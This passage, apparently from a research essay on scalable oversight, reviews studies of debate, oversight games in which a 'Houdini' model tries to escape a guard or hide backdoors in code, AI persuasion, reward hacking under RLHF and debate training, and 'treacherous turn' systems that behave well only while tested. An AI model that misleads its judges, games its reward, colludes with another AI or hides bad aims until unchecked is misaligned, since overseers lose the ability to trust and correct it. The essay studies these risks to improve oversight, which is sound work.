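| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | −37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | −43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | +6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | +11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | +43% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | +90% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Measured in percentage points, the gains support the paper's title, since people gained 16 and no model gained more than six. But Gemini 3 Flash was right 93 percent of the time before it read anything, so it could not have gained more than seven. To allow for this, the last column shows how the number of wrong answers changed, and by that measure GPT-5.2 benefited more from debate than people did.

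The experiments with people and those with models therefore differed in three ways at once: the type of judge, the size of the gap between judge and debater, and the room for improvement. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the gap was narrow for the commercial models and that they did not vary it directly.

The human result is also weaker than the 16-point gain makes it look. Based on the percentages, about 92 people probably judged these debates, and with so few, a score of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. This group also started below the average for all the human conditions, which was 48.5 percent before the debates, so some of its gain may be a return to the average. Another group, who read a debate before discussing it with others, went from 52.0 to 63.0 percent. That gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two results together make it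 fairly likely that debate helped people somewhat.

Carro and colleagues tried to give the models more room to improve by instructing half of the model judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half to hold a false one, which lowered average accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then significantly helped two of the five commercial models, GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10. But accuracy could depend heavily on the assigned belief. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91 percent of the time with the true belief and 13 percent with the false one. A person who scores 50 percent usually doesn't know the answer, whereas these models mostly did know it and were playing a part. Carro and colleagues also told the models to abandon the belief if the debate gave them good enough reasons, so the results partly measure how a model handles conflicting instructions.

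The most informative comparison may be between people and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. Gemma knew far more about the topics than the participants did, but after the debates it did no better than chance, while the participants gave more correct answers. Ranking these judges by knowledge would have wrongly predicted that Gemma would be the better supervisor. Small models seem to combine broad knowledge with poor judgment of arguments, while educated laypeople often know less but judge arguments well. Using small models in place of people may therefore change the kind of gap as well as its size.

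Groups of models were also a poor guide to groups of people. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 percent over a debate. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 50.5 to 53.8 percent, and seven copies did not do significantly better than three. Discussion slightly lowered the accuracy of seven copies but raised that of seven varied model judges from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The varied judges differed in both model and assigned personality, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain. Still, researchers who use models to study juries should probably avoid using only copies of one model.

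A cleaner comparison would use questions that a model and a group of people answer equally accurately without help. Both would then read the same debates. If their accuracy still changed by different amounts, room for improvement and prior knowledge would probably not explain the difference, and researchers could examine how the model and the people weigh arguments.

### Elo ratings and oversight games

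To see how supervision changes as the gap widens, researchers need a measure of the gap. Many use the Elo rating from chess, the kind of rating that Khan and colleagues gave their debaters. A player who is d points ahead should win

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the games. Equal players each win half. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 percent of the time and a lead of 400 points to 91 percent. Only differences matter, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change nothing.

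In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treated supervision as a game between a guard and an opponent, Houdini, who tries to escape the guard's control. Language models played both roles in four games, and the results gave each model one rating as a guard and another as Houdini. They compared these ratings with a rating of general ability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

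They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three phases. Below some level of general ability, a player is hopeless at the game, as a toddler is at chess. Above that level, skill rises linearly with general ability. Eventually more ability makes no difference because the player already plays perfectly, as any careful adult does at noughts and crosses. They tested this on a counting game in which the first player to reach 21 wins, and the models roughly followed this pattern. For the four oversight games, they used whichever simplified version of the curve best balanced fit against complexity.

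| Game | What the guard must do | As models become more capable | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among six players | Both sides improve, guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true answer after hearing two debaters | Guards improve, debaters stay level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Houdinis improve much faster than guards | 10.0% |
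| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a narrated story | Guards improve, Houdinis stay about level | 9.4% |

A debate judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so a predicted success rate of 51.7 percent means that the judge would learn almost nothing from the debate. Debate looks much safer than the other three games partly because a random guard almost never wins those.

Some of the curves also measure something other than skill at deception. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to write a fault that worked, but guards caught working faults about equally often whichever model had written them. Houdini's steep line therefore comes mainly from better programming, and it can't show what would happen if future models also became better at hiding things. In Wargames, Gemini 2.0 Flash narrated every story and decided whether the AI had escaped. It may have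 been unable to distinguish a brilliant escape plan from a merely colourful one, which would help explain why more capable Houdinis did no better.

### Many small steps

Engels and colleagues predicted these success rates for a chain of supervision to find out whether Cotra's small steps could add up to a large one. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, as they would if AI systems certified each other. Making the steps smaller makes each one safer but adds more steps that could fail.

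Suppose a guard has a 400-point advantage in the game over a Houdini of equal general ability, both sides' skill rises by one point for each point of general ability, and the final AI is 800 points above the first guard. The formula then gives these results.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
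| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, and they still fail two times out of three. If the guard had no advantage, extra steps would only lower the chance of success, and a single step would succeed about 1 percent of the time. Small steps therefore help only in tasks that favour the supervisor, such as those where a fault is easier to find than to hide. Even if the assumption of continuity holds and a method's performance changes smoothly from one level of ability to the next, the method can still become very unlikely to work over the whole distance.

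The calculation treats the steps as independent, so its estimate could be too high or too low. A trusted model with a subtle flaw that its supervisor missed may be more likely to pass that flaw on, so one failure could make the next more probable. But conditions that help one step may help them all, in which case the chain would do better than the product suggests.

The 400-point figures are also extrapolations. The 14 models tested had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the largest gap between any two was 274 points. By the Elo formula, people would prefer the stronger model about 83 percent of the time at that gap, compared with 91 percent at 400 points. To cover 400 points, the researchers had to extend their straight lines past the strongest or weakest model tested. They also assumed that every model would fall exactly on its line and that neither side would plateau. The predictions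 would be too pessimistic if Houdini's performance plateaued and too optimistic if the guard's did.

### Whether several gaps are better evidence than one

A trend across several small gaps is better evidence than a result at one, which does not show what will happen when the gap grows. Debate may help by ten points at the gap tested, but the benefit could be rising, falling or at its peak. Results at several gaps can distinguish these cases within the range tested. They can also reveal a peculiarity of one model, such as GPT-4's tendency to repeat quotations, which an experimenter who tested only one pair of models might mistake for a general feature of debate.

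It is less clear how far results from small gaps extend to larger ones. Kenton and colleagues found that debate without hidden information did little even for moderately weaker judges, and could hurt when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively conclude that debate works best in an intermediate range, where the debaters know something the judge doesn't but the judge can still follow them. If so, an experimenter who started with small gaps would see the benefit grow as the gap widened, and might wrongly expect it to keep growing at larger gaps, where it would shrink.

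The size of the gap may also be the wrong variable to measure. In the framework of Engels and colleagues, the same gap can lead to different results at different levels of ability. Suppose that for each point of general ability, a guard's rating in some game rises by half a point and Houdini's by a full point. If a guard today wins half its games against a Houdini 100 points more capable, then when both are 400 points more capable, the guard would win only 24 percent. After another 400 points, it would win 9 percent. Ratings in Backdoor Code follow roughly this pattern, so experiments with weak models would make supervision in that game look easier than it will be with stronger ones. In games where guards improve faster than Houdini, such experiments would make supervision look harder than it will be.

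Human supervisors' own ability will not rise much unless AI assistance raises it, so a trend in which only the debater improves is more relevant than one in which the judge improves too. Engels and colleagues' data can be read that way, by looking at how fast Houdini's rating rises while the guard stays fixed. In Debate it did not rise at all. Both debaters in that game become more capable together, so the one defending the truth can keep pace with the other. This is the most hopeful pattern in their results, but it rests on 20 questions from each of four collections and on models much weaker than today's.

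Researchers could test how well such trends extend before relying on them. They could fit a line using only pairs less than 150 points apart, record its predictions for pairs more than 250 points apart, and then run those games, which costs little with models. Repeated accurate predictions would justify extrapolating modestly beyond the data, and the size of the errors would show how quickly confidence should fall as the extrapolation lengthens.

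Such a test would still miss differences that appear only in more capable models. The stronger models in a current series mostly know more and reason better than the weaker ones, and a line fitted to their results reflects the particular mix of those two advantages. That mix will no longer apply if later models mainly get better at influencing a judge, or if training teaches them to exploit one. To find out whether people would follow the same line as model judges, researchers would need people to judge some of the same debates, at three or four points along the range. If human accuracy rises and falls with that of the models, results for the many gaps tested only with models become more informative about people. If it doesn't, adding more pairs of models will make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to human supervisors.

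## Persuasion, and systems trained to satisfy a judge

A model may get better at influencing its judges without learning more about the subject or reasoning better about it. Yudkowsky made this possibility central to sandwiching in his 2021 comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal. In his version, researchers try to build a system that doesn't mislead people who are easy to fool, in a field where people who are harder to fool can check the answers. The proxy gap is then a difference in how easily people are misled, which need not match a difference in knowledge, since some experts trust a confident colleague too readily and some laypeople trust nobody.

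Yudkowsky thought the checkers could show whether a method works, but only if the system is too weak to fool them as well and does not anticipate that they exist, and only if researchers do not make too many attempts. The number of attempts presumably matters because a bad method will eventually pass by luck. If each worthless method has a 5 percent chance of passing, at least one of twenty will pass about 64 percent of the time.

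A human expert who plays a dishonest debater usually knows that the researchers have the right answer. This rarely matters, because the expert's job is to persuade the judge and ends with the verdict, so the expert gains nothing by behaving well now to mislead someone next year. An advanced AI might have aims that extend beyond the study. If it knew that experts would check its answers today and that nobody could check them later, it might answer honestly while the checking lasted. The experts would then approve a method that had never been tested against a real attempt to deceive.

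Yudkowsky also worried that a method might succeed only because the AI couldn't yet model human psychology in detail. He would have preferred an AI that was superhuman at engineering but worse than people at understanding and manipulating them, if that is possible. Cotra agreed that this could be a very good route. Human experts would test a judge's resistance to persuasion harder than such an AI would, but current models don't fit that description.

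### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of this kind, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated their agreement again. A program randomly assigned each participant a human or an AI persuader, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

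The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue for and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

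| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in agreement, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Four days' notice and 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 16 hours of paid preparation in total | 9.7 points |
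| AI | 6 models | An instruction to provide information | About 13 points |

AI beat every group by a statistically significant margin, and no individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their one-point improvement was not statistically significant.

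The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to roughly their message length and reply speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the limits in place, the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of less than two points either way.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After the conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

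Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers, with paid volunteers as the audience. Experienced negotiators might do better than canvassers, and a doctor whom patients already trust might do better than either. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared answers, which may have slowed them. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less for supervision than for politics, because a judge usually gives a verdict straight after reading the argument. If developers train on that verdict, it still influences the system even if the judge later changes their mind.

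### What this means for experts who play the AI

Experiments with human experts in the stronger role probably understate how persuasive a superhuman AI would be, since current AI already persuades better than some of the most skilled people researchers could recruit. A judge who resists a champion debater might not resist a system that shifts opinion 50% more. This weakens positive results from human debates more than negative ones.

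The size of this problem depends on the experiment's format. Most debate experiments limit the length of each turn, and such a limit removed AI's advantage in persuading people. Human experts may therefore be fair substitutes for today's models in debates with short turns, at least as persuaders, but they would be poor substitutes for an AI adviser that answers at any length. Even at 50 words per message, where AI and people tied, future models may gain an advantage by learning to choose those words better than any person.

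Whether anyone argues back also matters. Hackenburg's participants heard only one side, as in consultancy. In debate, both sides become more persuasive together, and Khan and colleagues found that this made judges more accurate over the range they tested. A persuasion gap between the AI and the judge does less harm when a second AI is equally persuasive and has a reason to argue for the truth.

### Whether persuasion and truth came apart

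The policy positions had no correct answers, so the study can't show how often AI led people to a false conclusion. However, a program extracted the factual claims from the conversations and checked their accuracy by searching the web. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent.

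People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people's sense of having learned a lot. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

Persuasion and accuracy were therefore close to independent in this study, as neither lying nor telling the truth helped. The evidence is correlational, because the study did not randomly vary the persuaders' accuracy, and the number of claims may partly reflect something else that persuasive conversations share. Participants also had no reason to check anything. A judge paid for correct verdicts would be more careful, but an unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. Checking them at two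 minutes each would take well over an hour, and the conversation itself usually lasted less than fifteen minutes.

A single advocate who is right only half the time does not seem to help people answer factual questions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people chose the true statement 51 percent of the time before questioning one AI consultant and 49 percent afterwards. Debate did better in the same study, which fits the idea that people need an opponent to tell them which claims to doubt.

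### Hiring an expert and training a system

A lawyer's habits and knowledge formed long before the lawyer met the client. The client's approval affects whether the lawyer gets paid, but it doesn't change who the lawyer is. Training, however, changes the AI system itself, and after enough rounds of feedback the system consists largely of tendencies that its judge rewarded.

Suppose a judge approves 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of most kinds of wrong answer, but 95 percent of wrong answers of one unusual kind. The judge will look fairly reliable when tested with a human expert who never thinks of that kind of answer. A system in training tries many kinds of answer, and if it ever produces the unusual kind, training will favour it over right answers because the judge approves it more often. The judge assesses each kind of answer as well as before but now sees more of the unusual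 kind, so most of the answers they approve may be wrong.

Researchers call this reward hacking. Because of it, a judge's error rate against experts can greatly underestimate their error rate against a system trained on their verdicts, even if the expert and the system are equally capable. The difference comes from how each came to give its answers, which no measure of the ability gap captures.

Hackenburg's tournament resembles a small part of this process. It began with 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the most persuasive tenth. That group moved opinion by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for random workers, although better pay and more practice may explain some of the difference. Training selects over far more attempts, and each round starts from the winners of the last.

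Developers often train AI systems on human ratings, and the standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before the 2026 studies, Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this training can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed. Irving and Askell had described this danger as a possibility in 2019. Sandwiching studies should therefore measure how often evaluators approve wrong answers before and after training. A rise in approval alone could mean that the system had improved or that its mistakes had become harder to detect.

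### Training with an opponent

If a system learns to find a judge's weaknesses during training, an opponent that is also learning might expose them in time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported a benefit in 2024, but its questions were about stories that were hidden from the judge and that debaters could quote. Two studies in 2026 tried debate training on mathematics problems, where nothing was hidden from the judge. In both, one role writes a solution, another criticises it, and a weaker language model decides whether the solution is right. The solver is rewarded when the judge accepts the solution, and the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects it.

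Wells and colleagues found that the solver's answers became more accurate during training. But the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, and the weak judge increasingly rejected correct ones. They based their main curves on a single random seed and presented them more as an illustration than as a measurement.

The second study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), came from Google DeepMind and shares its first author with the earlier comparison of weak judges and strong debaters. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure what was happening.

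Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge never changed during training, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts correlated with the truth about as well as before, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
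|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between the first and last rows. That is only two percentage points, and the comparison uses three training runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy did not collapse. On a task without an answer key, developers could not see when accuracy peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

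### Why the two studies disagree

The solver became more accurate in both studies, but the judge's verdicts became less reliable in only one of them. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of this difference. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model that Wells's team trained had almost mastered its problems at the start. They think Wells's team therefore weakened it by limiting how long it could reason. The model that Kenton's team trained still had much to learn about both solving and criticising.

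The limits on the critic probably mattered more. The DeepMind team allowed it between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs with no limit, the critic soon won almost every time by exploiting the judge, and accuracy collapsed. The team thinks the same will happen in debate training with current models unless something restricts the players. The danger therefore appeared in both studies, and the more successful one contained it on one kind of task.

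This resembles the experiments with people, where limits on length and speed removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters, though AI still changed minds about as much as they did. The mechanisms may differ, since a model judge can be biased towards long answers for different reasons than a person. In both cases, the limit that protects the judge from bad arguments also excludes some good ones, because a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

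Training on the reward also overrode the critic's instructions. One prompt told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to argue against every solution. A human expert given the same instructions would probably keep following them, at least for the length of a study. Experiments that rely on an expert's honesty therefore depend on a trait that training can remove from an AI.

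In another test, the researchers rewarded the critic according to the correct answers. It learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but only slowly to bring the judge to the right verdict. Knowing the truth and convincing a weaker party of it were separate skills. A study that chooses its experts for their knowledge may therefore underestimate how much poor explanations reduce the judge's accuracy, or wrongly blame the judge for the resulting errors.

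### How far the training results carry over

Kenton's experiment comes close to what Yudkowsky described. The judge was easy to fool, and the system received no reward from the answer key, which was hard to game. The experiment also included real training, which experiments with human experts lack. But the gap in ability was small. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the new problems itself, eight percentage points below the solver's best. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning, the critic misled it more easily, although letting the solver reply made up for part of the loss.

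Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the solver had similar designs and training data, so the failures might be quite different when the gap is between people and superhuman AI. They add that developers may in practice use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case a model judge is the realistic choice. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post about the paper, people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but no longer judge individual answers.

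That plan would make experiments in which laypeople judge experts less important, but it would not remove the need for the comparison. The auditors would still have to recognise bad results, and if the work is beyond every human expert, they would be in the same position the judges were in, though with fewer cases and more time for each.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton also hypothesise that strong training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the process prevents this. Every run they tried without a critic supports this. If the hypothesis is true, replacing lay judges with experts would delay reward hacking without preventing it. A sandwiching experiment could test this with people. Researchers would train a system against a model that imitates lay judges, then show real laypeople and experts its answers from early and late in training. If both groups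 approved more wrong answers as training went on, expertise alone would not be a defence. If only the laypeople did, the experts could still serve as Yudkowsky's checkers.

### Systems that behave well only during the test

None of these experiments would expose a system that behaves well because it knows it is being tested, an objection Cotra raised to her own proposal. Such a system would cooperate throughout training and cause serious harm once it was sure training was over (a "treacherous turn"). Passing a test is evidence of good intentions only if a system with bad ones would be less likely to pass. If both kinds would pass 95 percent of the time, researchers can't use the result to tell which kind they have.

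Her reply was tentative. She thought that milder forms of treachery would probably appear before the full form, in models too weak to do catastrophic damage. Researchers who had worked closely with those models could find the tasks where treachery was most likely and study it there. She also thought that a significant share of the danger from AI comes from more ordinary failures, such as training that rewards the wrong thing, and that her experiments were better suited to those. She saw no equally practical research that dealt with treachery directly.

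The first part of this reply is plausible because deception takes skill, which systems usually acquire gradually. Kenton's team saw a crude example when they instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it sometimes wrote openly that it was supposed to be wrong. With further training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because that was rewarded more. But the researchers had supplied this instruction themselves, and they call the test relatively mild. A tendency a system had learned for itself might be harder to detect and remove.

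Early warnings also help only if people respond to them well. Yudkowsky expected that tools for reading a system's internal reasoning might give a few warnings, and that developers would continue anyway because of competition. Training a system until the warnings stop can reward concealment as well as honesty. For this reason, Cotra was wary of selecting systems that look good to the tools researchers use to inspect them.

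The objection defeats one part of the comparison between experts and superhuman AI. How a human expert or a current model behaves in a study doesn't show what a superhuman AI would choose to do when nobody can check, even if the study closely matches the gap in ability.

An experiment can still show which falsehoods judges catch, how long they take and whether an opponent helps, provided the stronger party really tries to mislead them. These findings are about people, so they hold whether a future AI deceives constantly or only once. But an AI that held back in the role of liar would make the judges look better than they are. Two AIs that already shared a hidden aim could also cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only when both sides try as hard as they can to win.

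Human experts have an advantage over models here, because researchers can pay them to deceive and be fairly confident that they will try. But they persuade less well than AI already does. Having both play the liar before the same judges would help separate these problems. If judges caught a model more often than they caught human experts, even though the model had proved more persuasive elsewhere, researchers would have reason to suspect that it was bad at this task or was not really trying.

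## Games and mathematics, where AI has passed the best people

Chess and Go programs have beaten the best human players for years, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve. These fields come closest to a direct test of the comparison behind sandwiching, because researchers can observe both the gap between amateurs and champions and the gap between champions and machines, and ask whether the two are alike. However, a finished game or a checked proof shows who was right even when nobody understands why, and most work that people would want to supervise has no such check.

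### Equal gaps in chess ratings

A strong club player might be rated 2,000, a world-class grandmaster 2,800, and a leading chess engine roughly 3,600 on engine rating lists. Under the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead should score about 99 percent of the points, with a draw counting as half. The club player could therefore expect about two draws in a hundred games against the grandmaster, as could the grandmaster against the engine. Measured by expected results, the two gaps are the same size, but the comparison is loose because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines.

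But ratings measure who wins, not whether the weaker player can follow the stronger player's explanation. If a club player asks why a knight belongs on a certain square, a grandmaster can point to a weak pawn or an exposed king, in terms that chess teachers have used for generations. An engine gives the grandmaster a numerical evaluation and a sequence of moves, and he has to work out the reason himself. That leaves him worse off than the club player. He does have an advantage over someone questioning a busy human expert, because he can try every alternative he can think of and see how the engine refutes it, until the position is simple enough to judge for himself.

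The gap between club players and grandmasters also differs in kind from the gap between grandmasters and engines. Grandmasters were once rated 2,000 and improved through study and practice, so much of the first gap is knowledge that some people acquire. No person has come near an engine's rating of 3,600, partly because people can't calculate as many positions. An experiment in which club players supervise grandmasters could therefore misjudge how much of an engine's play a grandmaster could follow, even if the two gaps were equal in rating points.

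Researchers could measure this directly by showing club players a grandmaster's move and a plausible mistake, each with the play that might follow, and asking which is better. Grandmasters would judge an engine's moves in the same way. If both groups were right equally often, rating differences would be useful for predicting how well a weaker player can supervise a stronger one, as well as who is likely to win.

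### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Grandmasters can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas that people lacked in the self-taught chess program AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns of internal activity that accompany a particular kind of plan, and kept those that carried information missing from human games and that a second AI could learn to use. They then chose chess positions to illustrate each one.

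Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800 and one slightly lower. Each first solved 12 or 16 puzzles covering three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the variations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried an equal number of new puzzles on the same concepts. The counts below follow from the percentages the researchers report.

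| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, but only by eleven puzzles in total, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Answers were also scored only on whether the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. Grandmasters often mentioned that move in their notes and then played something else, and one found it but missed the finer points of the plan behind it. The scores could therefore understate or overstate what they understood.

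A person can approve of a superhuman move without seeing everything that makes it good. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square from which Black could drive it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. After seeing the variations, the grandmaster called this clever, because the advanced pawn made one of Black's plans worse and gave White something to attack. These were good reasons, but Schut and colleagues' analysis adds another that his comment did not mention. In one variation White later gives up the queen, which leaves White with a better position if the pawn has advanced and a lost one if it hasn't.

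These results give some support to Cotra's assumption of continuity. However, the researchers had selected concepts that seemed teachable, and the players still missed more than half of the new puzzles after training. The study also did not test whether the players could distinguish AlphaZero's real recommendations from bad ideas falsely attributed to it.

### What Go players learned

A much larger body of evidence comes from professional Go. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman program to estimate how each of 5.8 million moves played by professionals between 1950 and 2021 changed the player's chance of winning. Players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also departed from earlier human play more often, and their new moves were more likely to be good than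 novel moves had been before.

Professionals evidently learned something from machines that no person could have taught them. But some of the improvement may come from memorising moves, which helps a player win without helping them judge the machine. The program that scored the moves is also similar to the programs that players study, so the score partly measures agreement with those programs. That is reasonable in Go, where such programs demonstrably win, but a supervisor may become better at agreeing with an AI without becoming better at noticing when it is wrong.

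### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

Even in Go, machines can make mistakes that no champion would make. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it did not play Go well in general. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without a computer's help during play.

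KataGo would beat a champion, the champion would beat Pelrine, and Pelrine beats KataGo. No single rating can represent this, because anyone rated above the champion is also rated above everyone below the champion. This is a clear example of the uneven ability that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect from AI.

Amateurs have no comparable trick against human champions, who would see through it after a game or two. An experiment with human experts in the stronger role would therefore not show that supervisors may be able to find weaknesses in a system that outperforms them, although in this case another program had to find the weakness first and people then copied its method. Nor would the experiment show that a system with an almost perfect record may fail badly in situations nobody has tried. A supervisor who trusted KataGo because of its results against professionals would have had no warning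 of the weakness.

### Choosing between honest and dishonest advisers

Chess engines don't try to mislead the people who consult them, so volunteers on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, used human advisers to add deception. In their trials, a weaker player faces a stronger opponent with the help of three advisers who are better at chess than the player. One is honest and the other two want the player to lose. In the first game, described in *Deception Chess*, an outsider assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private. The opponent was the chess program Komodo. In the second game, the player was new to chess and faced a version of Komodo rated 1400.

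The rules remove some of the evidence people normally use to judge experts, so the player must judge the advisers by their arguments alone. The player cannot watch the advisers play practice games, because such a track record might not exist for a superhuman AI's most important advice. The organiser also thought advisers should not use engines, because they would then be unable to explain the moves they recommended.

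One of the dishonest advisers recommended a king move that everyone else called terrible, and he found it hard to abandon. He felt he had to keep defending it, because an honest adviser wouldn't give way to people he knew might be lying unless they showed him a concrete refutation. A reader replied that an honest adviser could stand by his opinion and still offer an acceptable alternative. Someone with more practice at lying might have thought of this during the game. As Irving and Askell worried, human experts may be unconvincing liars for reasons that would not apply to an AI.

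A few games cannot show how often people choose the wrong adviser. A loss is also hard to interpret when the opponent is stronger, since a player rated 200 points lower should score only about 24 percent even without dishonest advice. One reader suggested using an opponent weaker than the player, so that a defeat would show that the advice had done harm. Researchers could also have an engine evaluate every decision, which would show how much each piece of bad advice worsened the player's position, without waiting for the result. They could then repeat the experiment with grandmasters in the weaker role and engines recommending good and bad moves, to test whether the best players are as easy to mislead as amateurs.

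### What the rules of a game provide

Cotra excluded Go because winning provides a training signal that health advice lacks. AlphaGo Zero could learn from wins and losses even if top professionals could not reliably recognise its best moves.

Existing games research shows how people learn from a machine that is already superhuman, but not whether their approval could have made it superhuman. The difference matters because people may reject what they do not understand. When the Go program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in one game surprised both Lee and the commentators. If professionals had trained AlphaGo by approving moves that looked good to them, they might have taught it not to play that move.

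Researchers could find out by applying Cotra's hindsight check to Go. They could train one program only on professionals' verdicts about pairs of moves and another on wins and losses, then have the two play each other. The second program would be a reference stronger than any human expert, which an ordinary sandwiching experiment lacks. The professionals could also judge moves with the help of debate or other assistance, and the researchers could measure how much each method narrowed the gap in strength between the programs.

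### Experts who grade a machine's mathematics

Mathematics has no final score, and for most of its history mathematicians accepted a proof when others had read it and found no mistake. Experts have been able to check some recent AI proofs this way. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Experts could follow the argument even though none of them had found it. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that nine mathematicians checked and explained it. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, would have recommended it to the field's most prestigious journal without hesitation.

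Checking takes much more work when a system produces many answers and most are wrong. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in ordinary language, then checks and revises them. Its developers gave it 700 problems marked as open in a list of Erdős's questions (Feng et al., *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). An automated check first discarded most of the attempts. Of the 200 answers that human graders could then clearly mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 meaningfully answered the question Erdős had in mind. The graders therefore worked through about 15 candidates for every useful one.

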